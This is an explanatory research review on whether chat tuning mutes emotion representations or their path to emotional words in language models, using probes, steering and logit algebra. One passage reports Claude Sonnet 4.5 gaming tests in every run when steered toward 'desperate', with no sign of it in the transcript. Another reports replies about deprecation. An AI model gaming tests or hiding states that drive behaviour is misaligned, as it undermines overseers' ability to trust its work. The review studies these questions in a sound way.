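# Whether chat tuning weakens the path from emotion representations to emotional words in language models

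## What it would mean for chat tuning to weaken the path from emotion to words

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside these networks that represent emotion concepts like joy, fear or desperation, and they can measure how strong each pattern is while the model writes. Chat assistants tend to keep an even, professional tone, and researchers sometimes measure a strong emotion pattern at a point where the reply shows no sign of emotion.

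A developer first trains the network to predict the next token across a huge body of mostly human writing. The resulting base model will continue an angry letter about as readily as an appliance manual. Post-training then turns it into a chat-tuned model that answers as an assistant. This usually combines supervised fine-tuning (imitating example conversations), preference optimization (making the answers that judges preferred more likely) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers that the model produced itself). If the assistant sounds flatter than the base model, post-training is the likely cause, but it could have flattened the tone in several different ways.

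In this research, "emotion" means a functional representation that responds to emotional situations and influences the text that follows. The measurements do not show whether a model feels anything.

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) gave Reddit-style posts to models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and trained small classifiers, known as probes, to identify each post's emotion from the model's internal activity alone. For the chat-tuned Qwen3-4B, the probe picked the right label out of seven (six emotions and neutral) 79% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Another model judged the tone of the replies, and rated only 18% of Qwen3-4B's replies to angry posts as angry and 14% of its replies to disgusted posts as disgusted. Zhang and Zhong interpret this as evidence that representing an emotion is separate from the policy for expressing it. That seems right,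 but the gap is less surprising given that the probe detected the *user's* emotion, and a competent assistant that registers a user's anger will often answer calmly.

A harder case comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which measured emotion representations on the assistant's turn in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also altered them directly. In one experiment, the model had to write a function that summed a list faster than legitimate Python code can. Without intervention, it gamed the tests in 30% of runs. When the researchers added a small amount of the "desperate" representation, it gamed them every time, and they found no clear sign of desperation in the transcript. Subtracting the same amount of "calm" also raised the rate to 100%, but the text was then full of capital letters and outbursts. Even within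 one model and task, whether the change showed in the words depended on which representation the researchers altered.

Other papers report similar gaps between internal activity and output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers could read "panic" from a model's internal activity during safety tests even when the output did not mention it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) covers prohibited concepts rather than emotions, but makes the general point that keeping something out of the output and clearing it from internal activity are partly separate goals.

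### From a vector inside the model to a word on the page

At every token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

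A token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream and that token's column of the unembedding matrix (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). Each layer adds its output to the stream, so each layer also adds a share to the logit. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses this property to measure how much individual components contribute directly to a prediction. The map from residual stream to logits is only approximately linear because a normalization step comes before the unembedding.

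An emotion vector is a direction in the residual stream. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, averaged again over all the stories for one emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They then removed the directions that varied most on emotionally neutral text, since those probably reflect something other than emotion. An emotion's activation at a given token is how far the residual stream there points along the resulting vector. Researchers also have other ways of finding an emotion inside a model, and "emotion feature" is a convenient name for whatever they find.

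Multiplying one of these vectors by the unembedding, a technique called the logit lens, shows which tokens it directly promotes. For "desperate", these included "urgent" and "bankrupt". Some path from emotion to words exists even before chat tuning. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied the method to the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B and found that the "proud" vector promoted "proudly" and "beaming". Other vectors gave messier results, such as "inspired", which promoted "neglected" and "dusty".

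### The suppression claim, and summaries that lose their feeling

*Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) was early to suggest that tuning weakens this path. It claims that language models have an inherent ability to express emotion, which strong alignment with human values has suppressed.

Dong and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. They had each model answer 500 questions twice, once neutrally and once in a specified emotion, and took the average difference in activity at each layer as the emotion vector. When asked how it was, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally answered that it was functioning properly and had no feelings. With the anger vector added at every layer, it ranted about hating its job and its life. On 400 test questions, a general emotion vector (the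 average of five) raised the same model's score on a classifier for emotional text from 0.33 to 0.85. Scores also rose for most of the other models, although Qwen2.5's fell from 0.57 to 0.50 and rose to 0.83 only when the vector was doubled.

This is good evidence that chat-tuned models still have a working route from some internal direction to emotional language. It is little help in judging whether alignment weakened that route, because Dong and colleagues did not compare the chat models with their base versions, which might need just as big a push. The vectors may also carry the decision to *sound* emotional along with the emotion itself, because they come from comparing replies in an emotional voice with replies in a neutral one.

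Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, measured a loss of emotion in models' output. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they compared a supervised baseline's summaries of Reddit posts and news stories with summaries produced after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model that approximates human preferences scores each summary. Their main measure was sentiment variance, or how widely the summaries spread on a sentiment classifier's scale. A low value means that most summaries are close to neutral.

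They report that RLHF cut this variance by 30–40%, but the drop in individual settings ranged from 12% to 65%. The baseline's variance was 0.210, and RLHF lowered it to between 0.184 and 0.073, depending on one training parameter. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, lowered it to between 0.168 and 0.141. Three annotators who looked at 50 pairs of summaries also rated the RLHF ones as more neutral, with an average score of 2.1 against 3.4 for the baseline.

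Krasitskii and colleagues' account of the cause is harder to accept. RLHF normally includes a KL penalty for drifting away from the supervised model, and they attribute about 82% of the pressure against emotional tokens to it. Their printed breakdown seems to show instead that 82% of the KL term's *own* influence on those tokens is negative, compared with 75% for another term and 58% for the reward. The penalty also pulls the model back toward the supervised baseline, which is the more emotional of the two, so a heavier penalty should preserve emotional language. In their results, however, the heaviest penalty goes with the emotionally flattest summaries. Relaxing the penalty on emotional tokens did bring variance back up from 0.121 to 0.158, so it has some effect, but the study does not explain what the penalty is doing.

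The flattening looks real, but the comparison is between two stages of post-training and doesn't include a base model. The measurements cover only outputs and training gradients, so they don't show whether the emotion features inside the flatter models were weaker.

### Four explanations

Suppose a user writes that their dog has died. The base model, writing a friend's reply, makes "heartbroken" a likely next word. The chat-tuned model is more likely to write something like "I'm sorry for your loss" and then list practical steps. At least four different changes could explain this difference.

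Post-training may have *erased* the feature, so that the tuned model no longer has any direction that separates sadness from other emotions. A new probe trained on the tuned model's activity would then fail. This is the most drastic explanation and the easiest to check. It already looks weak, because Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, compared base and chat-tuned Gemma 2 models at three sizes and found nearly the same arrangement of 171 emotion vectors in both.

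Or the feature may survive but fire less. The assistant is in effect a character, and post-training may have made that character calmer about things like rude messages and failed tests. Its even tone would then accurately reflect the model's internal state. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) seems to have produced something close to this. It trained a chat-tuned Gemma model to prefer calm replies, using DPO on 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles. Highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, and the paper's measure of negative emotion inside the model also fell.

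A third possibility is *gating*, in which the feature is intact and fires as strongly as before, but each unit of its activation raises the logits of emotional words less. In the strict sense, a weakened path from emotion to words means gating.

Finally, another signal may *outweigh* the emotion feature. The feature still raises the logit of "heartbroken" as much as it did in the base model, but the other signal, such as a preference for professional phrasing, lowers that logit or raises those of competing words. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) studies a similar conflict in factual recall, using prompts that set a true answer against a counterfactual one. It projects the residual stream onto the vocabulary at successive layers and compares the logits of the two answer tokens. The same kind of comparison could track "heartbroken" and "sorry" across layers.

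The difference between these possibilities matters to anyone who judges a model's state from its text. If the feature fires less, the text is a fair guide. Under gating or competition, the text can be calm while the representation is as strong as ever, and the representation might still affect decisions, as "desperate" did in the coding task. Soligo and colleagues worry that training away only the expression could leave hidden emotions that drive behavior and are harder to detect.

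### The algebra of a muted word

We can use a little algebra to distinguish the explanations. This illustration is much simpler than a real network, but it shows which measurements are necessary.

Let $a$ be the activation of an emotion feature at some token, and let $G$ be the path strength for a particular emotional word: how many logits the word gains for each unit of activation. The feature's contribution to the word's logit is then $a \cdot G$. If post-training changes the activation by $\Delta a$ and the path strength by $\Delta G$, the new contribution is $(a + \Delta a)(G + \Delta G)$. Multiplying out and subtracting the old contribution gives the change from base to tuned:

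$$\Delta(aG) = G \cdot \Delta a + a \cdot \Delta G + \Delta a \cdot \Delta G$$

Here $a$ and $G$ are the base model's values. The term $G \cdot \Delta a$ is the loss from the feature firing less, and $a \cdot \Delta G$ is the loss from gating. The product $\Delta a \cdot \Delta G$ is nonzero only when both $a$ and $G$ change. The formula leaves out a competing signal because that signal does not pass through the emotion feature. It adds a separate amount, which can be negative, to the word's logit.

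Path strength has two parts. When a layer adds an emotion vector to the residual stream, the stream carries that vector along to the end, where the unembedding turns it into logits. This is the direct part. On the way, later layers also read the vector and write new material in response, and that material has its own effect on the logits. An "afraid" feature might lead a later layer to add something like "this is urgent", which then favors "immediately". This is the indirect part. In symbols,

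$$G = u_w \cdot v + u_w \cdot (J - I)\,v$$

where $v$ is the emotion vector and $u_w$ is the word's column of the unembedding. $J$ is a matrix, known as the Jacobian, that gives the change in the final residual stream for a small change at the layer where $v$ sits. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the part of the change that passes through untouched, so taking it away from $J$ leaves the work of the later layers. (The formula ignores the final normalization.) *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* combines the Jacobian with the unembedding in this way to estimate what an activation disposes the model to say. The same calculation also covers later positions in the text, since later tokens can draw on what the model stored at earlier ones.

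Post-training could change the direct or the indirect part and leave the other alone. For example, a base model might have a direct part of 0.2 and an indirect part of 0.3, for a total of 0.5. If tuning changes the indirect part to −0.075, the total falls by three quarters, to 0.125. Anyone who looked only at the direct part would see 0.2 in both models and conclude that tuning had no effect.

A Jacobian describes only small changes near the point where it is measured. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) stresses this limit and adds that an average of Jacobians over many prompts need not behave like any one of them. So even within one model, $G$ can vary with the prompt, the token, and how active the feature already is.

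### A worked example

Suppose a sadness feature in a base model has activation 4 and a path strength of 0.5 for the word "heartbroken". The feature adds 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 to the word's logit. Adding $x$ to one token's logit, with the others fixed, multiplies that token's odds by $e^x$, so the odds of "heartbroken" increase by a factor of about 7.4. If the word would otherwise have had a 1% chance, it now has about a 7% chance.

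In the chat-tuned model the net effect is only 0.5 logits. The odds go up by a factor of about 1.65, and the same word gets from 1% to about 1.6%. To a reader the tuned model has nearly stopped using the word. Three routes lead to the same number:

| | Activation $a$ | Path strength $G$ | Competing signal | Net effect | Logits gained when steering adds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
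| Tuned, feature fires less | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Tuned, gating | 4 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tuned, competing signal | 4 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Distinguishing the last three rows takes two measurements, because the output alone can't separate them. The researcher first reads the sadness feature's activation. If it has dropped from 4 to 1, the feature fires less. If it is still 4, the researcher adds 4 units of the emotion vector and measures the change in the logit of "heartbroken". A gain of 0.5 points to gating. A gain of 2.0 means the path is as strong as it was in the base model, so something else must be lowering the word's logit. Neither measurement is enough alone, since an activation of 4 fits both gating and competition, and a steering gain of 2.0 fits both a quieter feature and a competing signal. Erasure needs no row because the researcher would find no sadness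 feature to read.

Real cases will probably combine both changes. If tuning halves activation to 2 and path strength to 0.25, the net effect is again 0.5. The fall in activation contributes −1.0, the fall in path strength another −1.0, and the joint term +0.5, for a total change of −1.5. The share of the muting due to gating then has no single correct value, because the joint term belongs equally to both changes.

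The competition row also assumes that the competing signal ignores the emotion. Suppose instead that post-training has built something like a regulator, which responds to sadness by pushing toward composed wording, in proportion to how sad the context is. At activation 4 it contributes −1.5, or −0.375 per unit. Steering by 4 more units then adds 2.0 to the word's logit and another −1.5 through the regulator, for a net gain of 0.5. This is the same result as gating, and it counts as gating under the definition of path strength, because the regulator is part of the indirect path from the feature to the word. But the mechanism is very different from a weakened connection. Telling the two apart takes a finer intervention, such as removing the composed signal and steering again. A regulator is plausible, since Sofroniew and colleagues suggest, from how their model represents two speakers' emotions,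 that it may contain circuits for emotional regulation.

The readings are comparable only if an activation of 4 represents the same amount in both models. If tuning has changed the overall size of the residual stream, or someone has scaled the two vectors differently, a fall in $a$ may come with a matching rise in $G$ and reflect only the difference in scale. Sofroniew and colleagues reduce this problem by stating their steering strengths as a fraction of the residual stream's average size. A push of 4 units is also large, and large pushes can break a model in ways that have little to do with emotion. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, 93% of Llama 3.1's answers normally stayed on topic. Adding the general emotion vector once lowered this to 61%, and adding it twice lowered it to 32%. Steering in several small steps and measuring the logit at each is safer than using one large step.

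### Whether there is any suppression to explain

The discussion so far has assumed that the tuned model has a flatter tone, which still needs to be tested. The baseline for that test is not obvious, because a base model takes its tone from the document it is continuing. A fair comparison therefore has to start both models from the same text.

Soligo and colleagues did this for frustration in three model families, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. They took 20 replies in which chat-tuned Gemma came to sound upset and cut some off after 20 tokens, while the text was still neutral, and others at the first emotional phrase. Another model paraphrased these openings to remove Gemma's style. The base and chat-tuned versions of each model then each wrote 50 continuations of every opening, and a judge scored each continuation for frustration from 0 to 10.

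The three base models behaved similarly, but they diverged after post-training. From the neutral openings, chat-tuned Gemma reached a score of 5 or more in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base model. Chat-tuned Qwen and OLMo did so in 0%. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the neutral openings came from only ten number puzzles, all of which had already drawn distressed responses from Gemma. The split between families also appears with the openings that were already emotional, which makes it more convincing.

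Post-training can therefore add emotional expression as well as remove it, and its effect can differ between emotions. The same tuning might mute anger while adding warmth to the model's self-reports. Gemma expresses more frustration after post-training, so the change in output is positive and the same algebra applies with the signs reversed. The frustration feature may fire more often or more strongly, each unit of activation may have a larger effect on the words, or post-training may have removed something that used to suppress the frustration.

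## Whether emotion representations survive chat tuning

Several researchers have used the same extraction procedure to look for emotion vectors in base models and their chat-tuned versions. In nearly every pair, both models have the vectors, arranged in much the same way. This suggests that post-training usually doesn't erase a model's emotion representations.

### Extracting emotion vectors

The most detailed comparison, by Hollowell, uses the procedure that Sofroniew and colleagues developed on Claude. Anthropic did not release its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new ones to the same design. There are 1,200 stories for each of the 171 emotions, spread evenly over the same 100 topics. The emotions share topics because if most of the grief stories were about funerals, for example, the "grief" vector would partly represent funerals.

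Hollowell recorded the residual stream about two thirds of the way through each network (layer 31 of 46 in the largest model) and averaged it from the 50th token of each story onward, because the emotion may not be clear before then. Let $m_e$ be the average over all the stories for emotion $e$.

Subtracting the grand mean removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as being English fiction in Claude's style:

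$$u_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} m_{e'}$$

For the final cleaning step, Hollowell ran each model on 500 emotionally neutral dialogues and computed the principal components of its activity, which are the directions along which it varies most. The procedure takes enough components to cover half the variance and removes the part of each emotion vector that lies along them. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), which applies a smaller version of the method to two other open models, writes this step as

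$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_K$ are the neutral components, each of length 1. Hollowell suspects that they mostly encode word frequency, text length and formatting, but did not check.

### Comparing two sets of vectors

Emotion vectors from different models can't be compared directly. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers at each token position, while the 27B model has 4,608. Even when two models have the same width, training may have rotated the space in which they represent emotions. Researchers usually measure how the emotions relate to one another within each model, then compare those relationships across models.

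For every pair of emotions, the researcher computes the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. With 171 emotions this gives a table with 14,535 distinct pairs. If $A$ is the base model's table and $B$ the tuned model's, Hollowell's agreement score is the cosine between the two tables:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}$$

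A score of 1 means that the tables match up to a constant factor.

Cosines don't change when all of a model's vectors are rotated together or made longer or shorter. This suits a test of erasure, because an erased emotion would lose its pattern of close and distant neighbors, but it also means the table can't distinguish between the other explanations for a flat tone. The table could look the same if the tuned model responded to every emotion half as strongly, or if tuning had turned all the emotion vectors away from the directions that the unembedding reads, which would weaken the direct path to emotional words.

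### Gemma 2 before and after tuning

Hollowell compared base and tuned Gemma models at three sizes (2B, 9B and 27B parameters), and compared the sizes with each other. Agreement between the tables was between .9917 and .9964 in all nine comparisons. To see how much of the remaining difference was noise, Hollowell repeatedly resampled the stories and rebuilt each model's table. In every model, 95% of the resampled pairs agreed at .9976 or higher, so the differences between models are real but very small. Tuning did not change the table consistently more or less than changing model size did.

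An overall score could still hide a large change in one emotion, since each emotion appears in only 170 of the 14,535 pairs. To check for this, Hollowell used four fifths of the emotions to fit a rigid map (one rotation and one change of scale) from one model's vectors to the other's, then used the map to predict the vectors of the remaining emotions. In all three base–tuned pairs, every emotion's predicted vector was closer to its actual vector than to any of the other 170, so tuning had not mixed up any of the emotions.

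However, Hollowell could pass the test just as well with vectors built from the models' fixed token embeddings, without running the network. Much of the shared order may therefore come from the words in the stories.

Hollowell also fixed a set of more specific measures in advance. Two of them rely on valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how energized it is). Among the 171 vectors, the main axis of variation roughly follows human ratings of valence, and the second follows arousal. Most measures had a *floor*, which is the smallest change that Hollowell would count as a finding, chosen before seeing any of the results. The floor protects against treating a trivial difference as important just because a large dataset makes it statistically detectable. These are four of the measures:

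| Change from base to tuned | 2B | 9B | 27B | Mean | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main axis's correlation with valence | +.054 | +.062 | +.052 | +.056 | .15 |
| Second axis's correlation with arousal | −.136 | −.023 | −.089 | −.083 | .15 |
| Second axis's share of variance (percentage points) | −0.09 | −0.36 | −0.53 | −0.32 | 1.0 |
| Similarity of nine preselected emotion pairs | +.001 | .000 | +.006 | +.002 | .03 |

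At the two-thirds layer, every measure that had a floor stayed within it. Tuning may still have had an effect, because the changes in valence and arousal go in the same direction at all three model sizes, and the second axis's loss of variance remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The floor for correlations is also too high. Hollowell calculated it as if the two models' correlations came from separate samples of emotions, but both use the same 45 human-rated emotions, so much of the sampling error is common to both models and cancels out. Hollowell estimates that this makes the floor six to fifteen times stricter than necessary. In an exploratory analysis that allows for the overlap, both correlations shifted reliably. So tuning probably moves the geometry by a small, consistent amount, and the study is much stronger evidence against a large change than against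 a small one.

The drop in the arousal correlation means only that the order of emotions along one axis matches human ratings slightly less well. It does not show that the assistant's calmer tone has carried over into the representations. The correlation is also sensitive to the choice of layer. In the base 2B model, reading the next layer up raises it from .499 to .656, a bigger change than tuning made at any model size.

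Tuning moved some emotions much more than others. Hollowell aligned each base model's two main axes with those of its tuned version and measured how far every emotion had shifted. "Regretful" was among the five largest shifts at every model size, "guilty" among the top six and "remorseful" among the top thirteen. These shifts may be related to how often chat assistants apologize, but this part of the study was exploratory. When Hollowell tested self-conscious moral emotions as a group, they showed no detectable extra movement, though the test included only seven of them. The shifts also don't necessarily mean that the emotion vectors became weaker.

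### Emotional text without emotion words

A probe can do well on emotional stories without detecting much beyond vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this with static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. The stories followed Anthropic's protocol, which forbids naming the emotion or using its synonyms. Averaging each story's word vectors identified the right one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. A chat-tuned model could therefore lose much of its emotion processing, and a probe could still do well on these stories.

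In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, tried to make the test harder by writing 96 short vignettes that convey eight emotions through situations and behavior alone. One grief vignette describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and a small urn by the other seat. Each emotion appears in three kinds of situation, so that a probe can't detect grief, for example, just by recognizing bereavement. Another 96 neutral texts cover the same topics. Keeman tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

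Keeman scored the probes by AUROC. For two classes, this is the chance that a probe ranks a random emotional text above a random neutral one, so guessing gives .5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes scored 1.000 on all six models, although one of the figures for tuned Gemma is .999. The probe classified none of 24 detailed but unemotional narratives as emotional, so it was not just detecting vivid writing.

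Telling the eight emotions apart was slightly harder, and the base model scored slightly higher than the tuned model in each pair, at .954 versus .933 for Llama 1B, .988 versus .981 for Llama 8B, and .989 versus .987 for Gemma 9B. With 12 vignettes per emotion, the confidence intervals for base and tuned models overlap in all three pairs, so these data are too few to establish that tuning causes even this small loss.

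A probe might also separate emotional from neutral text perfectly even if tuning had halved the distance between their representations, so a perfect two-way score can't rule out partial damage. The vignettes also don't fully avoid the vocabulary problem. Keeman checked them against lists of emotion and sentiment words, but words like "urn" carry strong associations without appearing on such lists.

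Keeman found a less consistent pattern when comparing how individual texts cluster. In base Llama 8B, texts grouped mainly by whether they contained emotion words, while in the tuned version they grouped mainly by emotion. Gemma 9B showed the opposite change, with clearer emotion clusters in the base model. This need not conflict with Hollowell's nearly identical tables for the same Gemma pair, because the two studies measured different things. Hollowell averaged 1,200 stories per emotion, which removes most of the variation between texts, and Keeman's clusters depend on that variation. The clusters were weak in all six models, and Keeman treats this analysis as exploratory.

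### Other model families

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extended the comparison to six families of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong gave each model short third-person passages about 21 emotions (including "neutral"), took the activity at the last token, and subtracted the mean over all 21. Jeong then built a table of the similarity between each pair of emotions and compared the tables by Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the pairs rank by similarity.

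In five families, the base and tuned tables correlated at .918 (Llama 3.2 3B) to .985 (Mistral 7B). Tuned models from different families correlated at .74 to .92, so a tuned model usually correlated more strongly with its own base version than with another developer's model. These correlations are lower than Hollowell's scores, but the scales differ, and Jeong had far less text per emotion.

The exception was Gemma 3 1B, whose base and tuned tables correlated at only .190, probably because the measurement failed. In the base model, even unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of .997, so almost all its representations pointed in the same direction. From about layer 12 on, the calculations stopped producing valid numbers at the precision Jeong used. The base model's table also correlated at around .2 with every other model's, as one would expect if it was mostly noise.

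Jeong suggests that post-training gave this model most of its emotional structure, but the evidence comes from this one model, which Jeong also flags as unreliable. If Jeong is right, this is evidence against the view that chat tuning erases emotion representations, because the tuned version's table looked much more like those of the other model families than the untuned version's did.

Jeong's other warning is more serious for this question. Jeong also extracted vectors while the tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote emotional stories, and the resulting tables correlated with the reading-based ones at only .09 and .36. An emotion vector that survives tuning when the model reads may therefore not be the one that matters when it writes. How much weight this result deserves is unclear, because the writing-based vectors were unstable: changing details like the number of samples and the token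 position produced almost unrelated tables.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested whether models represent an emotion the same way in different kinds of text. They extracted emotion directions from neutral sentences paired with emotional rewrites, then compared these with directions from human-written material, including tweets, news headlines and German plays. For English text, the average cosine similarity between the two sets of directions rose from .84 in base Llama 3.1 8B to .93 in the tuned version, and from .88 to .90 in OLMo 2. The tuned Llama also had 4.8% more neurons per layer that could reliably identify an emotion, and neither this nor the higher similarity fits the idea that tuning erases emotion representations.

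Their finer measurements did show an effect of tuning. The distances between texts became more uneven from one dataset to another, and about half the layers in tuned OLMo 2 showed severe distortion. Probe accuracy on human-written text rose in some settings and fell in others.

Reichman and colleagues directly compared a base model with its tuned version only for Llama. They ranked the emotions along each of the three main axes, and the two versions' rankings correlated at .73, .82 and .81. That is a fairly strong match, but base Llama's rankings correlated about as well with those of OLMo's base model (.75, .86 and .77). The data also have only nine emotion categories, so a few swapped places can lower the correlation noticeably.

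Most of this evidence comes from small models. Hollowell reports one larger-scale result from Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), who studied a single "pain" direction in 25 models of up to 72 billion parameters. The direction separated painful sentences from matched controls about equally well in base and tuned models.

### Reading a story and answering a user

Erasing emotion representations is therefore a poor explanation for the assistant's flat tone, at least in the open models that researchers have compared. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. Hollowell did not alter vectors or measure output, so the study can't show that Gemma relies on this geometry when it writes. Keeman changed the model's answers by copying activity from one text's run into another's, but those answers were emotion labels, which are very different from the tone of a reply.

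Hollowell also gave both versions of each model plain stories, without the formatting that marks user messages and assistant replies. This keeps the comparison fair, but it tests the tuned model in the conditions most like its original training, where changes specific to the assistant role may not appear. Claude, a chat-tuned model, wrote the stories, so the vectors capture emotion as Claude writes it in fiction. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* acknowledges this limit.

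Keeman's prompts are different but no closer to a chat. Each prompt contains two labeled examples followed by a vignette, and the probe reads the model's activity at the colon after "Answer", just before the model names an emotion. Keeman tried leaving out the examples in one model, which barely changed the results, but the task was still to classify someone else's emotion.

Comparing the base and chat-tuned models on the assistant's own turn gives results that are hard to interpret because, as Soligo and colleagues point out, base models have no training in the chat format. A difference could mean that post-training changed the emotion representation, or just that the base model did not treat the text as a conversation.

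## How strongly emotion representations fire before the assistant replies

Chat tuning can preserve an emotion vector but make it less active, which could explain the assistant's even tone without any weakening of the path from emotion vectors to emotional words. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this by measuring the same emotions in the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, just before the assistant's reply. Activation fell for playfulness and enthusiasm but rose for sadness and gloom, so post-training did not reduce emotion activity in general.

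### One set of probes for two models

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts for situations that an AI assistant in particular might face. Some were neutral questions, and others were psychologically challenging or emotionally charged. They gave both models the same prompts and measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each of 171 emotion vectors. They took these measurements at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Measurements at this token predict those during the reply. All the vectors came from the post-trained model, and the researchers used the same set for both models.

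Each model then has a profile of 171 readings. The base and post-trained profiles correlated at .83 on the neutral prompts and .67 on the charged ones. Post-training changed the readings in much the same way on both kinds of prompt: the two sets of shifts correlated at .90, although those on charged prompts were somewhat larger. These are some of the readings, averaged over all the prompts:

| Emotion | Base | Post-trained | Change |
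|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −.014 | .027 | +.040 |
| Gloomy | .002 | .033 | +.031 |
| Reflective | −.004 | .026 | +.030 |
| Heartbroken | .004 | .025 | +.021 |
| Calm | .007 | .011 | +.004 |
| Angry | −.017 | −.016 | +.001 |
| Happy | .011 | −.006 | −.018 |
| Exuberant | .009 | −.019 | −.028 |
| Playful | −.002 | −.030 | −.028 |
| Spiteful | −.006 | −.036 | −.030 |

The numbers are small because an emotion vector is one direction among thousands in the residual stream. A negative reading means roughly that the activity resembles that emotion less than it resembles the average emotion.

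Sofroniew and colleagues describe the change as a shift from outwardly expressive emotions toward introspective, restrained ones. This could explain part of the assistant's even tone, since a model with less "exuberant" activity should write fewer exclamation marks even without gating. But "calm" activation barely rose, and "heartbroken" activation also increased. If post-trained Claude is less likely than its base model to write "heartbroken" to a grieving user, lower activation at this token is probably not the reason.

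The readings also can't all fall together. Each emotion vector is a difference from the mean over all emotions, so the 171 vectors add up to zero, and for any activity $h$

$$\sum_e \lVert v_e\rVert \cos(v_e, h) = 0$$

If some readings go down, others have to go up, and in Claude 88 rose and 82 fell. The readings also moved further apart, whereas they would have moved closer to zero if every emotion had become fainter. They range from −.028 ("annoyed") to .035 ("empathetic") in the base model, and from −.044 ("impatient") to .050 ("empathetic") in the post-trained model. By this measure, post-training gave the assistant a more distinctive emotional profile. Some of the widening could come from the probes, though, since vectors taken from the post-trained model may fit that model better.

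The correlation of .90 suggests that much of the change is a constant offset, present whatever the user writes. A model with such an offset could start out gloomier and still react to bad news as strongly as before. To test for a weaker reaction, one would subtract each model's neutral readings from its charged readings and compare the differences. The profiles correlate less on charged prompts, so some weakening is also possible.

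Another of their experiments shows a similar offset. They asked both models how they would feel about each of 64 activities and took readings on the tokens that named the activity. The "blissful" reading is lower after post-training for all 64. It falls from .041 to .027 for creating something novel, and from −.010 to −.019 for giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack. More appealing activities still tend to have higher readings.

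### Replies that voice more unease

Sofroniew and colleagues also printed both models' replies to a few prompts where the readings had shifted a lot. In one, a user calls the assistant the wisest AI they have ever met and asks how it takes this. The base model replied that it was flattered but not perfect. The post-trained model replied that such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable". Its readings for "happy", "excited" and "jubilant" were lower than the base model's, and those for "vulnerable", "uneasy" and "troubled" were higher.

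In another prompt, the user asks how the assistant feels about the possibility that Anthropic could deprecate it, as it has earlier models. The base model answered that it had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. The post-trained model described "something unsettling about obsolescence". Activation of "docile" was high in both models. Post-training made "brooding" strongly active and sharply reduced activation of "self-confident" and "cheerful".

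In both cases the post-trained model expresses more unease than the base model, so post-training did not simply suppress emotion. The words and the readings also move in the same direction, as expected if the path between them still works. But these are single replies to prompts that the researchers picked for their large shifts, so they can't show how often this happens.

The base model is also a strange point of comparison. In its answer about deprecation, it introduces itself as an AI assistant created by Anthropic, presumably because its training text included conversations with assistants. The experiment therefore compares a base model imitating an assistant with a model trained to be one. The imitation may already show much less emotion than the same base model would when writing as a grieving friend, and comparing the two models at the colon would miss that difference.

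### Gemma 2 on neutral dialogues

Hollowell made a similar comparison in Gemma 2, using each tuned model's emotion vectors to read both the base and tuned versions. Hollowell ran both versions on the 500 neutral dialogues from the cleaning step and averaged each reading over all tokens from the 50th onward. Across the 171 emotions, the base and tuned readings correlated at .9967 in the 2B model, .9993 in the 9B and .9987 in the 27B.

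Much of this agreement comes from the average activity, which contributes to the reading on every dialogue. When Hollowell subtracted each model's average before taking the cosines, the correlation fell to .833 for the 2B model and .954 for the 27B. For the 9B model it fell to −.121, which means no agreement. A few highly variable dimensions of the residual stream caused the 9B result. Leaving out the most variable one brought that model's correlation back to .77, and leaving out the top two brought it to .92.

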